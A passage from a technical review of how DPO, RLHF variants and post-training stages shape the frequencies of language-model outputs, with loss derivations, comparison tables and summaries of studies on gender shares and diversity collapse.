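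On 100 survey questions, this lowered GPT-4o's mean TV from the real results from 0.46 to 0.36. Changes to spacing and punctuation had no such effect, and raising the temperature to 1.5 helped only a little. The error fell most on the questions where the answers became more varied.

Jang and colleagues offer some evidence that the improvement is not just noise, which is a concern because almost any added variety reduces the error when answers have collapsed. Noise should shrink the differences between groups, but the simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans came closer to the real one, and it was in the right direction on 76% of the questions instead of 64%. The error of 0.36 is still well above the 0.22 that GPT-4o achieved when it estimated each population's answers in one call.

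Varying the wording of a prompt can't be adjusted to match a particular target distribution. If a model always picks the first option on a list, shuffling two options makes it pick each half of the time, which matches a 50/50 target but is 20 percentage points off a 70/30 one. Misaki and Akiba saw this pattern when they gave 50 paraphrases with shuffled options to DeepSeek-R1. This approach came closest to their own method when the target shares were equal, but did worse when they were skewed.

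Paraphrases without shuffling are even less dependable. Jiang and colleagues used 100 wordings, but three of their models still collapsed on sentiment. It is also hard to predict which single wording will help. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B's error halved when the prompt stated the probabilities of both outcomes instead of just one, but DeepSeek-V3 did best when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1.

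### Requests that already settle the attribute

A program shouldn't apply the same target to every request. In July 2022, OpenAI announced that its image generator DALL-E 2 would show a wider range of people when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. That condition matters because a user who asks for a Japanese firefighter has already made the choice.

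Context can determine which value of an attribute is appropriate even when the prompt doesn't mention that attribute. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people for a time, after it had depicted German soldiers of the Second World War as people of several ethnicities. Google explained that it had tuned the product to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Google's account concerns tuning in general, so the case is better evidence about which distribution to aim for than about prompting.

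A program that assigns attributes can make the same mistake, and would make it very consistently. It needs to check whether the request, or the period and place the request refers to, already fixes the attribute. A language model can do this in a separate call before the program draws anything, because the check involves only one request at a time.

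## What output distribution does DPO aim at?

DPO adjusts a model's weights step by step to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model fits the preference pairs. DPO aims at the distribution with the lowest loss, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find it for a choice between two answers.

The distribution DPO aims at usually differs from the frequencies in the training pairs. If a model writes about women and men equally often, and is trained at a common setting of beta on pairs in which the story about a woman wins 60% of the time, it should end up writing about women 98% of the time. Pairs that split 50/50 should leave the model's frequencies unchanged, so the total collapse that Jiang and colleagues saw on such pairs needs another explanation.

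### The loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method with this loss:

L = −average of ln σ( β·ln[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β·ln[π(l)/π_ref(l)] ).

The average is over all pairs. In each pair, w is the winning answer and l is the losing one. π(w) is the probability the model being trained gives the winner, and π_ref(w) is the probability the reference model gives it. β is beta, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

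DPO uses β·ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] as a score for the answer y. The score is zero if training has not changed the answer's probability and positive if training has raised it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise contests from 1952, the probability that the first of two answers wins is σ applied to its score minus the second answer's score. The loss is low when these predicted probabilities agree with the winners in the data.

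Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. It then trains the language model to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The optimal distribution gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β), where r is the reward. Rafailov and colleagues solved this formula for r and substituted the result into the Bradley–Terry model. DPO therefore has the same optimum as RLHF when the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences, but it doesn't need a separate reward model.

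### The case of two answers

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and that A wins in a share p of the pairs. The odds of A are π(A)/π(B), and the difference between the two scores is

m = β·ln(odds of A / reference odds of A).

Each pair that A wins adds −ln σ(m) to the loss, and each pair that B wins adds −ln σ(−m), so the average is

L = −p·ln σ(m) − (1 − p)·ln σ(−m).

The slope of L with respect to m is σ(m) − p. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which means that σ(m) = p, or m = ln(p/(1 − p)). Putting this back into the definition of m gives

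odds of A = reference odds of A × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

The exponent exaggerates preferences. At a beta of 0.1, it raises the odds in the pairs to the tenth power. If A wins 60% of the pairs, the odds are 1.5, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58. A model that started out giving A and B equally often would then aim to give A about 98% of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove an equivalent formula and put the usual range of beta at 0.01 to 0.1. In their example, 80% of people prefer one answer, and at a beta of 0.1 the optimal model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

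The table shows the share of A at the lowest loss when the reference model is split evenly.

| Pairs won by A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The same formula applies to whole stories. If any story about a woman is preferred to any story about a man in the same share p of comparisons, then the probability of each story about a woman, relative to the stories about men, is multiplied by the same factor, and so is their total probability.

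The result also extends to attributes with more than two values. Because Jiang and colleagues picked the losers at random, when two values are paired, each wins in proportion to its target share, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. At the optimum, each value's probability is proportional to its reference probability times the 1/β power of its target share. This reproduces the target only if β is 1 and the reference model gives every value the same probability.

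### Pairs built at the target frequency

Building the pairs in the target proportions causes two problems. The first is that a skewed target produces a far more skewed output. Suppose the answer about a woman is preferred in 21% of the pairs, to match women's share of American software developers, and the reference model writes about women and men equally often. At a beta of 0.1, the model that minimizes the DPO loss then writes about a woman in roughly one of every 570,000 answers.

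Balanced pairs don't correct a biased reference model. With p = 0.5, the factor (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) is 1 at any beta, so a 90/10 model stays at 90/10, just as it does under a KL penalty with equal rewards. Raising beta to 1 stops DPO from exaggerating the preferences in the data, but it doesn't remove the reference model's bias. At that beta, starting from 90/10, pairs that A wins 60% of the time give 93% A.

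In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show that the bias inherited from the reference model remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so better preference data wouldn't remove it. They use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which the trained model virtually ignores a minority preference. For example, if the reference model gives one of two answers a probability of zero, no finite reward can raise that probability.

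Exaggerating raters' preferences is desirable for many purposes. Rafailov and colleagues mention a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about it but should not assert it in half of its answers. If 80% of raters prefer the correct answer, a model that gives it almost every time is better than one that gives it 80% of the time. But this exaggeration makes DPO a poor fit when the goal is to produce answers at particular frequencies.

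### Solving for the right share of wins

A developer who knows the formula can turn it around. To reach a given target, the pairs need

p/(1 − p) = (target odds / reference odds)^β.

For a model that starts at 90/10 and should end at 50/50, the ratio of the target odds to the starting odds is 1/9. At a beta of 0.1, one ninth to the power 0.1 is 0.80, so p is 44.5%, which means the common answer should be preferred in slightly less than half of the pairs. DPO can therefore aim at any split in principle, provided the reference model gives both answers some probability.

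But p has to be set precisely. Near an even split, an error in p changes the output probability by about 1/β times as much, or ten times as much when β is 0.1. If the common answer wins 45.5% of the pairs instead of 44.5%, the optimum moves from 50/50 to about 60/40. With 100 pairs per occupation, as in the data from Jiang and colleagues, the closest the developer can get to an even split is 45%, with 44 wins, or 55%, with 45 wins.

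Picking the winners at random is worse. With 100 pairs, the number of wins is typically off from its expected value by about five, and five extra wins would move the output from 50% to 88%. Reducing the typical error in the share of wins to one percentage point takes about 2,500 pairs.

The developer also has to measure the reference model's split accurately. If the true split is 85/15, pairs designed to balance a 90/10 split lead to 39/61. Each occupation needs its own p, because the 44.5% that balances a 90/10 split would shift a 60/40 split to 14/86.

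A larger beta makes the target easier to hit. At a beta of 1, the common answer has to be preferred in 10% of the pairs, which is 100% minus its share in the reference model. An error of one percentage point in p then moves the output by less than three points. Jiang and colleagues set p equal to the target share and didn't try this correction.

### Changing the loss

Researchers disagree about which part of the objective reduces variety. Slocum et al. and Xiao, Li et al. blame the KL penalty, while Sinha et al. blame the goal of a high average reward and write that the penalty "merely opposes this pressure". To prove that the penalty prevents collapse, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the best distribution gives every answer some probability if the reference model does.

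These claims fit together better than they seem to. Removing the penalty would make things worse, because the average reward on its own is highest when the model gives only the top-scoring answer. With a small penalty, the minority answer keeps some probability, but 0.0001% is of little use to anyone who wants 20%. The more useful complaint from Slocum and colleagues is that a single number, beta, controls two different things. One can write the KL divergence as

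KL(π‖π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref),

where the entropy H(π) measures how spread out the model's answers are. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) measures how improbable those answers are under the reference model. Raising beta rewards variety but also ties the model more closely to its old frequencies.

Slocum and colleagues give the two terms separate weights, α for entropy and β for cross-entropy. In their version of DPO, the loss for each pair is

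−ln σ( α·ln[π(w)/π(l)] − β·ln[π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)] ),

and the optimum is

odds of A = (reference odds of A)^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α).

Ordinary DPO is the case where α equals β. With α = 1, the odds in the pairs carry over to the model without exaggeration, and a small β reduces the influence of the reference model. With β = 0.1, training on balanced pairs moves a 90/10 model to 55/45. The small remaining bias disappears as β approaches zero.

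Xiao, Li and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a reward for entropy alone. The optimal distribution then gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the answer's reward. These probabilities equal the preference shares, regardless of the reference model's frequencies. They apply this in RLHF, so it requires a reward model.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, propose a different change, called IPO. DPO has no finite optimum when one answer wins every pair, because the odds that would predict a certain win are infinite. IPO instead trains each pair towards a fixed gap between the answers, with a setting τ in the role of beta. Working out its two-answer case in the same way gives

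odds of A = reference odds of A × e^((2p − 1)/(2τ)).

When A wins every pair and the reference model gives both answers equal probability, IPO with a τ of 1 produces A 62% of the time, while DPO produces it 100% of the time at any beta. Azar and colleagues also trained small numerical models on three answers with a clear order of preference. DPO put all the probability on the top answer at every setting they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when τ was large.

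The next table compares what the four methods aim at, with β and τ at 0.1 and α at 1. It assumes a perfect reward model for the entropy method.

| Reference share of A | Pairs won by A | DPO | IPO | DPO with separate entropy weight | RLHF with entropy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% | 73% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 55% | 50% |
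| 90% | 60% | 99.8% | 96% | 65% | 60% |

IPO keeps the odds finite but doesn't match the pairs' frequencies in general, and it inherits all of the reference model's bias. With more than two answers, its optimum also depends on which answers the developers chose to compare, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) explains. The other two methods look much better in theory.

In practice they have been harder to use at full strength. When Xiao, Li and colleagues rewarded entropy over all possible texts, the small model OPT-1.3B wrote nonsense. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the reward encouraged the model to spread probability over those too. The researchers therefore limited the entropy reward to answers that have at least a certain probability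 under the reference model, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest.

This version reduced the mismatch between the language model and the reward model, measured as a KL divergence over pairs of answers, from 2.23 to 1.57 in Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 in OPT-1.3B. A model that always chose one of two equally preferred answers would score ln 2, or 0.69, so an average of 1.57 is still a very poor match. This may be partly because the measure compares two particular texts, and a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one, however much people like it. For the same reason, the measure is weak evidence of how often an attribute would appear.

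Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model, with ordinary DPO and with their own loss. They then asked for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The DPO model often repeated the doctor's name and gender and the relationship to the patient. Setting α to twice β in their loss made the stories more varied and damaged the text much less than raising the temperature to 1.4 did.

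That setting is still far from matching preference frequencies. With β at 0.1 and α at 0.2, a 60% preference between two equally likely responses becomes an 88% preference after training. Slocum and colleagues found that quality began to fall at larger values of α, and that their method worked best between ordinary DPO and α = 1. They suggest that some exaggeration helps because it filters out noise. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the training data, and much of that may be error rather than real differences in taste.

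Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, use nearly the same loss, mostly to make outputs less varied. Their α multiplies β, so ordinary DPO has an α of 1, and matching frequencies at a β of 0.1 would take an α of 10. They tried values of α from 0.8 to 1.2, and the entropy of the outputs rose steadily from 0.98 to 1.72, as the formula implies. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was higher at an α of 0.9 than at 1 (28.8% against 26.4%), which gives developers a reason to lower α rather than raise it.

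### The collapse on balanced pairs

After DPO on balanced gender pairs, the error was 0.500 in every model. By this theory, it should have stayed at the reference model's level, which would have averaged about 0.31 if the reference was the original model, and lower if it was the fine-tuned model from the warm-up rounds.

The other data sets fit the theory somewhat better. On race, where the pairs were also balanced, the error after DPO was within 0.08 of the unmodified model's error in every case. On real gender shares, DPO should have exaggerated the skew until nearly every answer gave the occupation's majority gender. The four models' errors would then have depended only on the targets and been almost identical, but they ranged from 0.147 to 0.215 for the UK. The most complete collapse therefore happened in a case where the loss gives no reason for collapse.

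Jiang and colleagues attribute the collapse to preference optimisation being "mode-seeking", which they say forces the model towards a single best response. This is a fair description of the optimum when the pairs are uneven and beta is small, but not when the pairs are balanced, because then neither gender is the better answer.

The term "mode-seeking" comes from a different problem, that of fitting a simple distribution to a more complicated one. A single bell curve can't reproduce a distribution with two peaks. The curve that minimises the KL divergence in the direction that DPO uses often covers one peak and misses the other, but not always. Omura and colleagues give an example in which the curve with the lowest divergence spreads over both peaks. A language model that chooses between "male" and "female" doesn't have the bell curve's limitation, because it can represent every possible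 split between the two answers.

The cause therefore probably lies in how the data were built or how the training went.

#### One label per wording

The UK training set has 2,500 pairs, which implies one pair per wording. The pairs for each occupation are balanced as a group, but each wording has only one winning gender. If a model treats each wording separately, p is always 0 or 1. Azar and colleagues show that in this case DPO drives the losing answer's probability to zero at any beta.

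They warn that the same thing happens by chance in small data sets. If 80% of people prefer an answer but the data contain only a few comparisons, that answer may well win all of them. The loss is then the same as it would be if the preference were unanimous. They add that RLHF is less affected because reward models in practice don't fit the data perfectly, which keeps their scores finite.

This could explain why the answers to each wording lose their variety, but not why the answers agree across wordings. A model that learned a separate answer for each wording would answer "male" to half of the training wordings and "female" to the other half. Unless the test wordings happened to resemble only one half, the error for the occupation would be small.

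#### An unstable balance

Training moves towards the lowest loss in small steps and may not reach it. In DPO, the size of the update from each pair is proportional to the probability that the current scores give to the rejected response winning. If the model drifts towards men, the pairs in which the response with a woman was preferred produce larger updates, which should bring it back.

This correction is weak when beta is small. Suppose beta is 0.1 and a model has drifted to 99% men from a reference that is evenly split between men and women. The difference in scores is only 0.46, so the pairs that women win get a weight of 0.61 and the others get 0.39. The loss has risen from 0.693 to 0.719. In supervised fine-tuning on balanced examples, the same drift would raise the loss on the choice of gender from 0.693 to 2.31. DPO therefore corrects a lopsided model much less strongly, and an unlucky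 series of updates could move it far from an even split.

The correction grows with the drift. At 99.99% men, the weights are 0.72 and 0.28, which should be enough to pull most models back. With a beta of 0.01, they would be 0.52 and 0.48, so the missing beta for the DPO baseline matters a good deal.

Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues supports this explanation. Their method adds a loss that ties the probability of each answer's label to the target, and they combined that loss with DPO in the two Qwen models. When the target was equal gender shares, the larger model had an error of 0.26 for the UK and 0.50 for the US, while the smaller model had 0.50 for the UK and 0.10 for the US. The preference pairs were balanced in all four cases, and a general tendency to favor one best answer would be unlikely to produce the larger error for the US in one model and for the UK in the other.

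They also trained the same models without the loss on the labels, using KTO, a related loss that scores answers one at a time instead of in pairs. The larger model's error was 0.50 for the UK but 0.08 for the US, so the collapse isn't specific to DPO either. Jiang and colleagues think DPO causes trouble because its strict comparison within pairs disturbs the calibrated labels. Results that vary this much look more like unstable training, though the experiment can't show whether a second run of the same model would collapse in the same place.

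#### Lost probability on both answers

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair. If "male" and "female" both fall from 50% to 5%, their odds are still even and the loss is the same, but 90% of the outputs are now something else. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that this loss almost never has a unique optimum, because the pairs cover only a few of the possible answers.

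In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the winning answer's probability. They found it even when DPO training used only one prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Most of the lost probability went to harmless alternative spellings, such as "yes" without a capital.

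In another case, OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", but the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among those that gained most. Razin and colleagues trace the effect to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model. For these pairs, raising one answer and lowering the other largely cancel out, and the rest of the update can favour a third answer. IPO had the same problem. In a larger test, DPO lowered a model's rate of refusing unsafe requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, and leaving out the most similar pairs made the drop smaller.

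Short answers that differ only in whether they say "male" or "female" may well be similar in this sense. Displacement could then produce an error of 0.500 if probability moved to answers that name no gender and those answers still counted towards the total. It could also do so if probability moved to a phrase that implies one gender but never appears in the pairs, because no pair would counteract the shift.

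*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against a breakdown of this kind in ordinary DPO. Under training losses that rank answers by their average log-probability per token, 14 of 17 families of base models collapsed onto a single token or the forms of one word. One of these, Llama-2-7B, still put the best answer first in 99.5% of new comparisons while its outputs repeated the meaningless token "textt". Training had shifted the model's internal state in nearly the same direction for winning and losing answers, which hardly changed the difference between their scores. Ordinary DPO also produced such a shift, but its outputs remained intact even after three times the usual training.

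That reassurance may not extend to one-word answers. Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. At a beta of 0.1, training on a preference pair keeps changing the model noticeably until the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities has changed by about 30. That is 0.3 per token in a 100-token answer, but the full 30 on a single token in a one-token answer. Li and colleagues attribute DPO's stability to the small change it requires per token, so DPO could lose that stability when answers are very short.

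The gender test provides no direct evidence for any of these causes. Training on two opposite pairs for every wording would remove the first cause, and repeating the run with several random seeds would reveal the second. Tracking the combined probability of all answers that name a gender during training would test the third. Jiang and colleagues report no results from any of these checks.

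## What do the preference-training stages of released models do to output frequencies?

Jiang and colleagues built their preference pairs around a target distribution. Most developers use DPO to make models more helpful in general, with no target for how often each kind of answer should appear. Output frequencies still change, in two ways that can occur separately. The model may concentrate on fewer answers, as when the share of nurses it describes as women rises from 70% to 95%. It may also favour a different answer while staying equally varied, as when its nurses go from 70% women to 70% men.

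Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes outputs less varied. Researchers can now look for the training stage at which this happens, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes a copy of its OLMo and Tülu models after each stage. The base model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, and then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

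### Base models and their tuned versions

Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, asking each for single draws from five stated distributions. The mean TV distance to the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5-7B. The base models also sampled poorly, and all three missed both irregular five-option targets by at least 0.30.

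DPO can't be the only cause. Public descriptions of Mistral-7B's tuning mention supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning from human feedback, yet its error grew more than that of Llama, which was trained with human feedback in this way.

Additional training did not do the same damage in Qwen2.5-Coder, a control that starts from the same base model and adds trillions of tokens that are not instructions and answers. Its mean TV was 0.17, slightly better than the base model's 0.20.

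Jang and colleagues also varied the amount of tuning. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's, multiplied the difference by a factor α, and added the result back to the base:

weights = base + α × (tuned − base).

An α of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 extends the change from base to tuned by a quarter. The prompt stayed the same throughout. The table shows the mean TV.

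| Model | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base to supervised | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to instruction-tuned | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

In Qwen2.5, the average probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.59 at α = 0 to 0.85 at α = 1. The experiment is useful mainly because it changes only the weights. The ordinary comparison also changes the prompt, since base models get three worked examples and tuned models get a chat-style request. The error still grows when the prompt is held fixed. The OLMo 2 update contains no preference training.

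Gu and colleagues found the same contrast in Qwen3-8B as in OLMo 3 when they asked for a random digit. The tuned Qwen model put 66% on one digit and 31% on another, leaving less than 3% for the other eight, while its base model gave every digit between 5% and 14%. The total variation distance (TV) from equal shares is 0.77 for the tuned model and 0.12 for the base model, compared with 0.65 and 0.11 for the OLMo 3 pair. These figures compare only the first and last checkpoints, so they don't separate the effect of DPO from that of the other stages.

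### Where the variety goes

Jang and colleagues measured OLMo 2 7B before and after each post-training stage. The mean TV was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. DPO added 0.09, about as much as supervised fine-tuning and three times as much as reinforcement learning. The order was the same in a second run with a different random seed. However, DPO started from a model that supervised fine-tuning had already narrowed, so we can't infer from the 0.09 what DPO would do to a base model.

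In a study of freely chosen answers, most of the change in output frequencies came before preference training. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." and sampled 20 answers to each. The table shows the average entropy of the answers in bits. A drop of one bit is equivalent to halving the number of equally likely answers.

| Model | Base | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
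|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

DPO accounts for about a tenth of the total fall in entropy in the largest model and a quarter in OLMo 3 7B. In Tülu 3 it made almost no difference. The fall in the first step is probably smaller than it looks, though, because a base model often continues the prompt with text that isn't an answer, and Parikh's entropy counts that as variety.

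To get around this, Parikh compared each model's probabilities for about six popular answers per category. In 56% to 68% of categories, the base models already gave the highest probability to the answer that 105 other language models gave most often, against 17% by chance. Supervised fine-tuning didn't raise that share. So the preference for "oak" seems to come from pretraining, and tuning makes the model answer "oak" more consistently.

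Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, reached much the same conclusion using longer answers. They sampled Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models 50 times on each of 100 open-ended requests. The responses were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages made them only slightly more similar.

They then fine-tuned a Llama base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on unrelated topics, and asked it for metaphors about time. It favoured "river", although no training example used that image. Adding one example with the image a model already favoured raised that image's share to 48–92%, depending on the topic. Adding one example with an odd image, such as "Time is a sandwich", had no effect.

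Fortier and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. That claim is too strong, since in their own results five to seven copies of the odd metaphor were enough for the model to learn it. Jiang and colleagues likewise changed gender shares substantially with 100 examples per occupation. A more accurate conclusion may be that ordinary tuning data rarely repeat anything often enough to overturn an existing preference.

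Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, tested how much the wording of a request affects output frequencies at each training stage. They used 15 tasks, such as picking a random digit, and 100 lead-ins ranging from a playful drum roll to "According to my calculations, the number is". In the base models of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, the frequencies varied greatly with the lead-in. After supervised fine-tuning, they were nearly the same across lead-ins and resembled one of the base model's 100 distributions. DPO and reinforcement learning then moved more probability onto the options already common in that distribution.

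The resemblance arises partly because Samanta and colleagues chose the base distribution closest to the tuned model's. The loss of sensitivity to the lead-in after tuning doesn't depend on that choice. Because a base model's frequencies vary with the lead-in, a single prompt summarizes them poorly, which is a problem for every base-to-tuned comparison here.

#### Why the studies disagree about DPO

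The size of DPO's effect depends on the data and on the state of the model after the previous stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared two lines of OLMo 3 7B trained in the same three stages on different data. The Think line was trained on reasoning written by two other models, while the Instruct line was trained on broader sources. For 15 tasks, they sampled 16 outputs per prompt and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

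| Line | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

DPO removed little in the Think line and much more in the Instruct line, even as a share of what was left (11% against 37%), but both lines ended at about the same level. The gap can't be attributed to a single cause, because the lines used different preference pairs and the Instruct line started its supervised stage from the Think line's supervised model.

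Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on a set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

Varied wording can also hide the loss of diversity from a reader who skims. In the Think line's stories, a measure of vocabulary variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while diversity in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

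Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the loss of variety in sampled answers to DPO rather than supervised fine-tuning. The evidence comes mainly from Zephyr, a model built on Mistral-7B. Liu sampled ten answers to each question and counted the questions for which all ten fell into one group of similar responses. The share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. But it was only 0.5% for Tülu 3, which had also gone through DPO, so these results are weak evidence about DPO in general. The measure also counts only complete agreement, so it would miss a drop from ten kinds of answer to two.

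The overall direction is at least consistent in OLMo 2 7B. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured diversity differently, on two sets of prompts, and diversity fell at every training stage, including DPO.

### DPO apart from the other stages

Comparing several methods on the same starting model and task isolates the effect of DPO better. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B, trained to summarise Reddit posts and then tested on news articles. Diversity in meaning was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after KTO, 0.24 after DPO and 0.21 after PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. In a variant with supervised training on the news data, all of these methods scored 0.30 or 0.31. DPO can therefore nearly halve the variety of a model's summaries, but the effect depends on the rest of the training.

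Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, describe a case closer to the nurse stories. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed data format. Before further training, the model named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. The DPO pairs preferred correctly formatted answers to incorrectly formatted ones, regardless of the name, city or job. After DPO, the attributes were nevertheless less varied across 10,000 outputs.

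The narrowing may come from training on a finite sample. A common name appears in more of the winning answers, so more updates raise its probability, and rare names may not appear at all. The optimum of DPO doesn't explain the narrowing, because it leaves the ratios among equally preferred answers unchanged. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that the narrowing was worse in online DPO, which fits this guess. In online DPO, the pairs come from the model as it trains, so each loss of variety carries over into the next batch of pairs.

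Preference pairs can change an attribute's frequencies even when they have nothing to do with that attribute, which matters for anyone who wants to control one attribute with DPO.

### Which answer gains

In Parikh's census, different training stages moved the frequency of one answer in opposite directions. When Parikh asked for any word at all, 46% of the answers from the 105 models were "serendipity". The base model of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave that word in 199 tries. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the model's most common answer, at 14%. DPO reduced it to 7%, and reinforcement learning to 2%. Over the 96 prompts as a whole, DPO made the same model's answers slightly less varied, even though it made "serendipity" less common.

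The most detailed evidence on demographic frequencies comes from Gadhia and colleagues, who followed OLMo 3 7B through all four training stages. They asked the model for short narratives about people in 15 occupations, with or without a university degree. In one setting the prompt stated the person's gender, and in the other the model had to choose it. They collected 9,600 narratives in each setting, at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.

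When the model chose the worker's gender, models from every later training stage wrote about women more often than the base model did. Gadhia and colleagues report this as an odds ratio, which is the odds that the worker is a woman divided by the same odds for the base model, adjusted for occupation, education and temperature. The last two columns convert each odds ratio into the percentage of workers who would be women in an occupation where the base model would make 50% or 10% of them women.

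| Stage | Odds ratio (95% interval) | From 50% | From 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 2.31 (1.72 to 3.11) | 70% | 20% |
| DPO | 2.77 (1.65 to 4.65) | 73% | 24% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 (2.14 to 4.62) | 76% | 26% |

Most of the shift in the gender split occurs during supervised fine-tuning. DPO multiplies the odds by a further 1.2, or three to four percentage points in these examples. However, DPO's own effect could be zero, because Gadhia and colleagues compared each stage with the base model, not the previous stage, and the intervals overlap almost entirely.

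The comparison with the base model is weakened by a difference in prompts. The base model continued a text ending in "The [occupation] is", whereas the tuned models got an instruction. The odds ratio is also an average over occupations, so some occupations may have moved the other way.

Whether the shift is an improvement depends on the target. Compared with US labour statistics, the base model already produced too many women in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered for the study, and in most occupations this excess grew with each stage. If the target is an equal split, the shift helps in some occupations and hurts in others. An odds ratio of 3.14 moves an occupation from 10% women to 26%, which is closer to an equal split, but moves one from 90% to 97%, which is further from it.

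Tuning made women more frequent in all occupations, but the stereotyped differences between occupations persisted. Averaged over the four stages, the odds of a woman were 8.2 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter as for an artist.

When the prompt stated the gender, supervised fine-tuning changed the narratives in ways that a count of women and men would not show. It made the narratives about men more varied in content by 0.99 standard deviations, but those about women by only 0.27. It also made both less positive in tone, with a larger drop for men. When the model chose the gender itself, most of these differences between women and men disappeared.

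The rise in variety from the base model to the supervised one contradicts the other studies. It may be due to the fixed opening of the base model's prompt and the inclusion of low temperatures. The next step, from supervised fine-tuning to DPO, agrees better with those studies, since variety in content fell for women and men in both settings. With stated gender, for example, the gain over the base model shrank from 0.99 to 0.69 for men and from 0.27 to 0.03 for women. This suggests that DPO narrowed the stories more than it changed the gender of the people in them, though Gadhia and colleagues didn't test this step separately.

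They looked for the source of the extra women in the supervised training data, which contain about 2.1 million examples. Words such as "she" and "mother" occurred 7.7% more often than their male counterparts, so they made up 52% of the gendered words. This surplus is far too small to explain odds that more than double. Where the data mentioned one of the 15 occupations, the person was usually a man, which should have pushed the model toward men.

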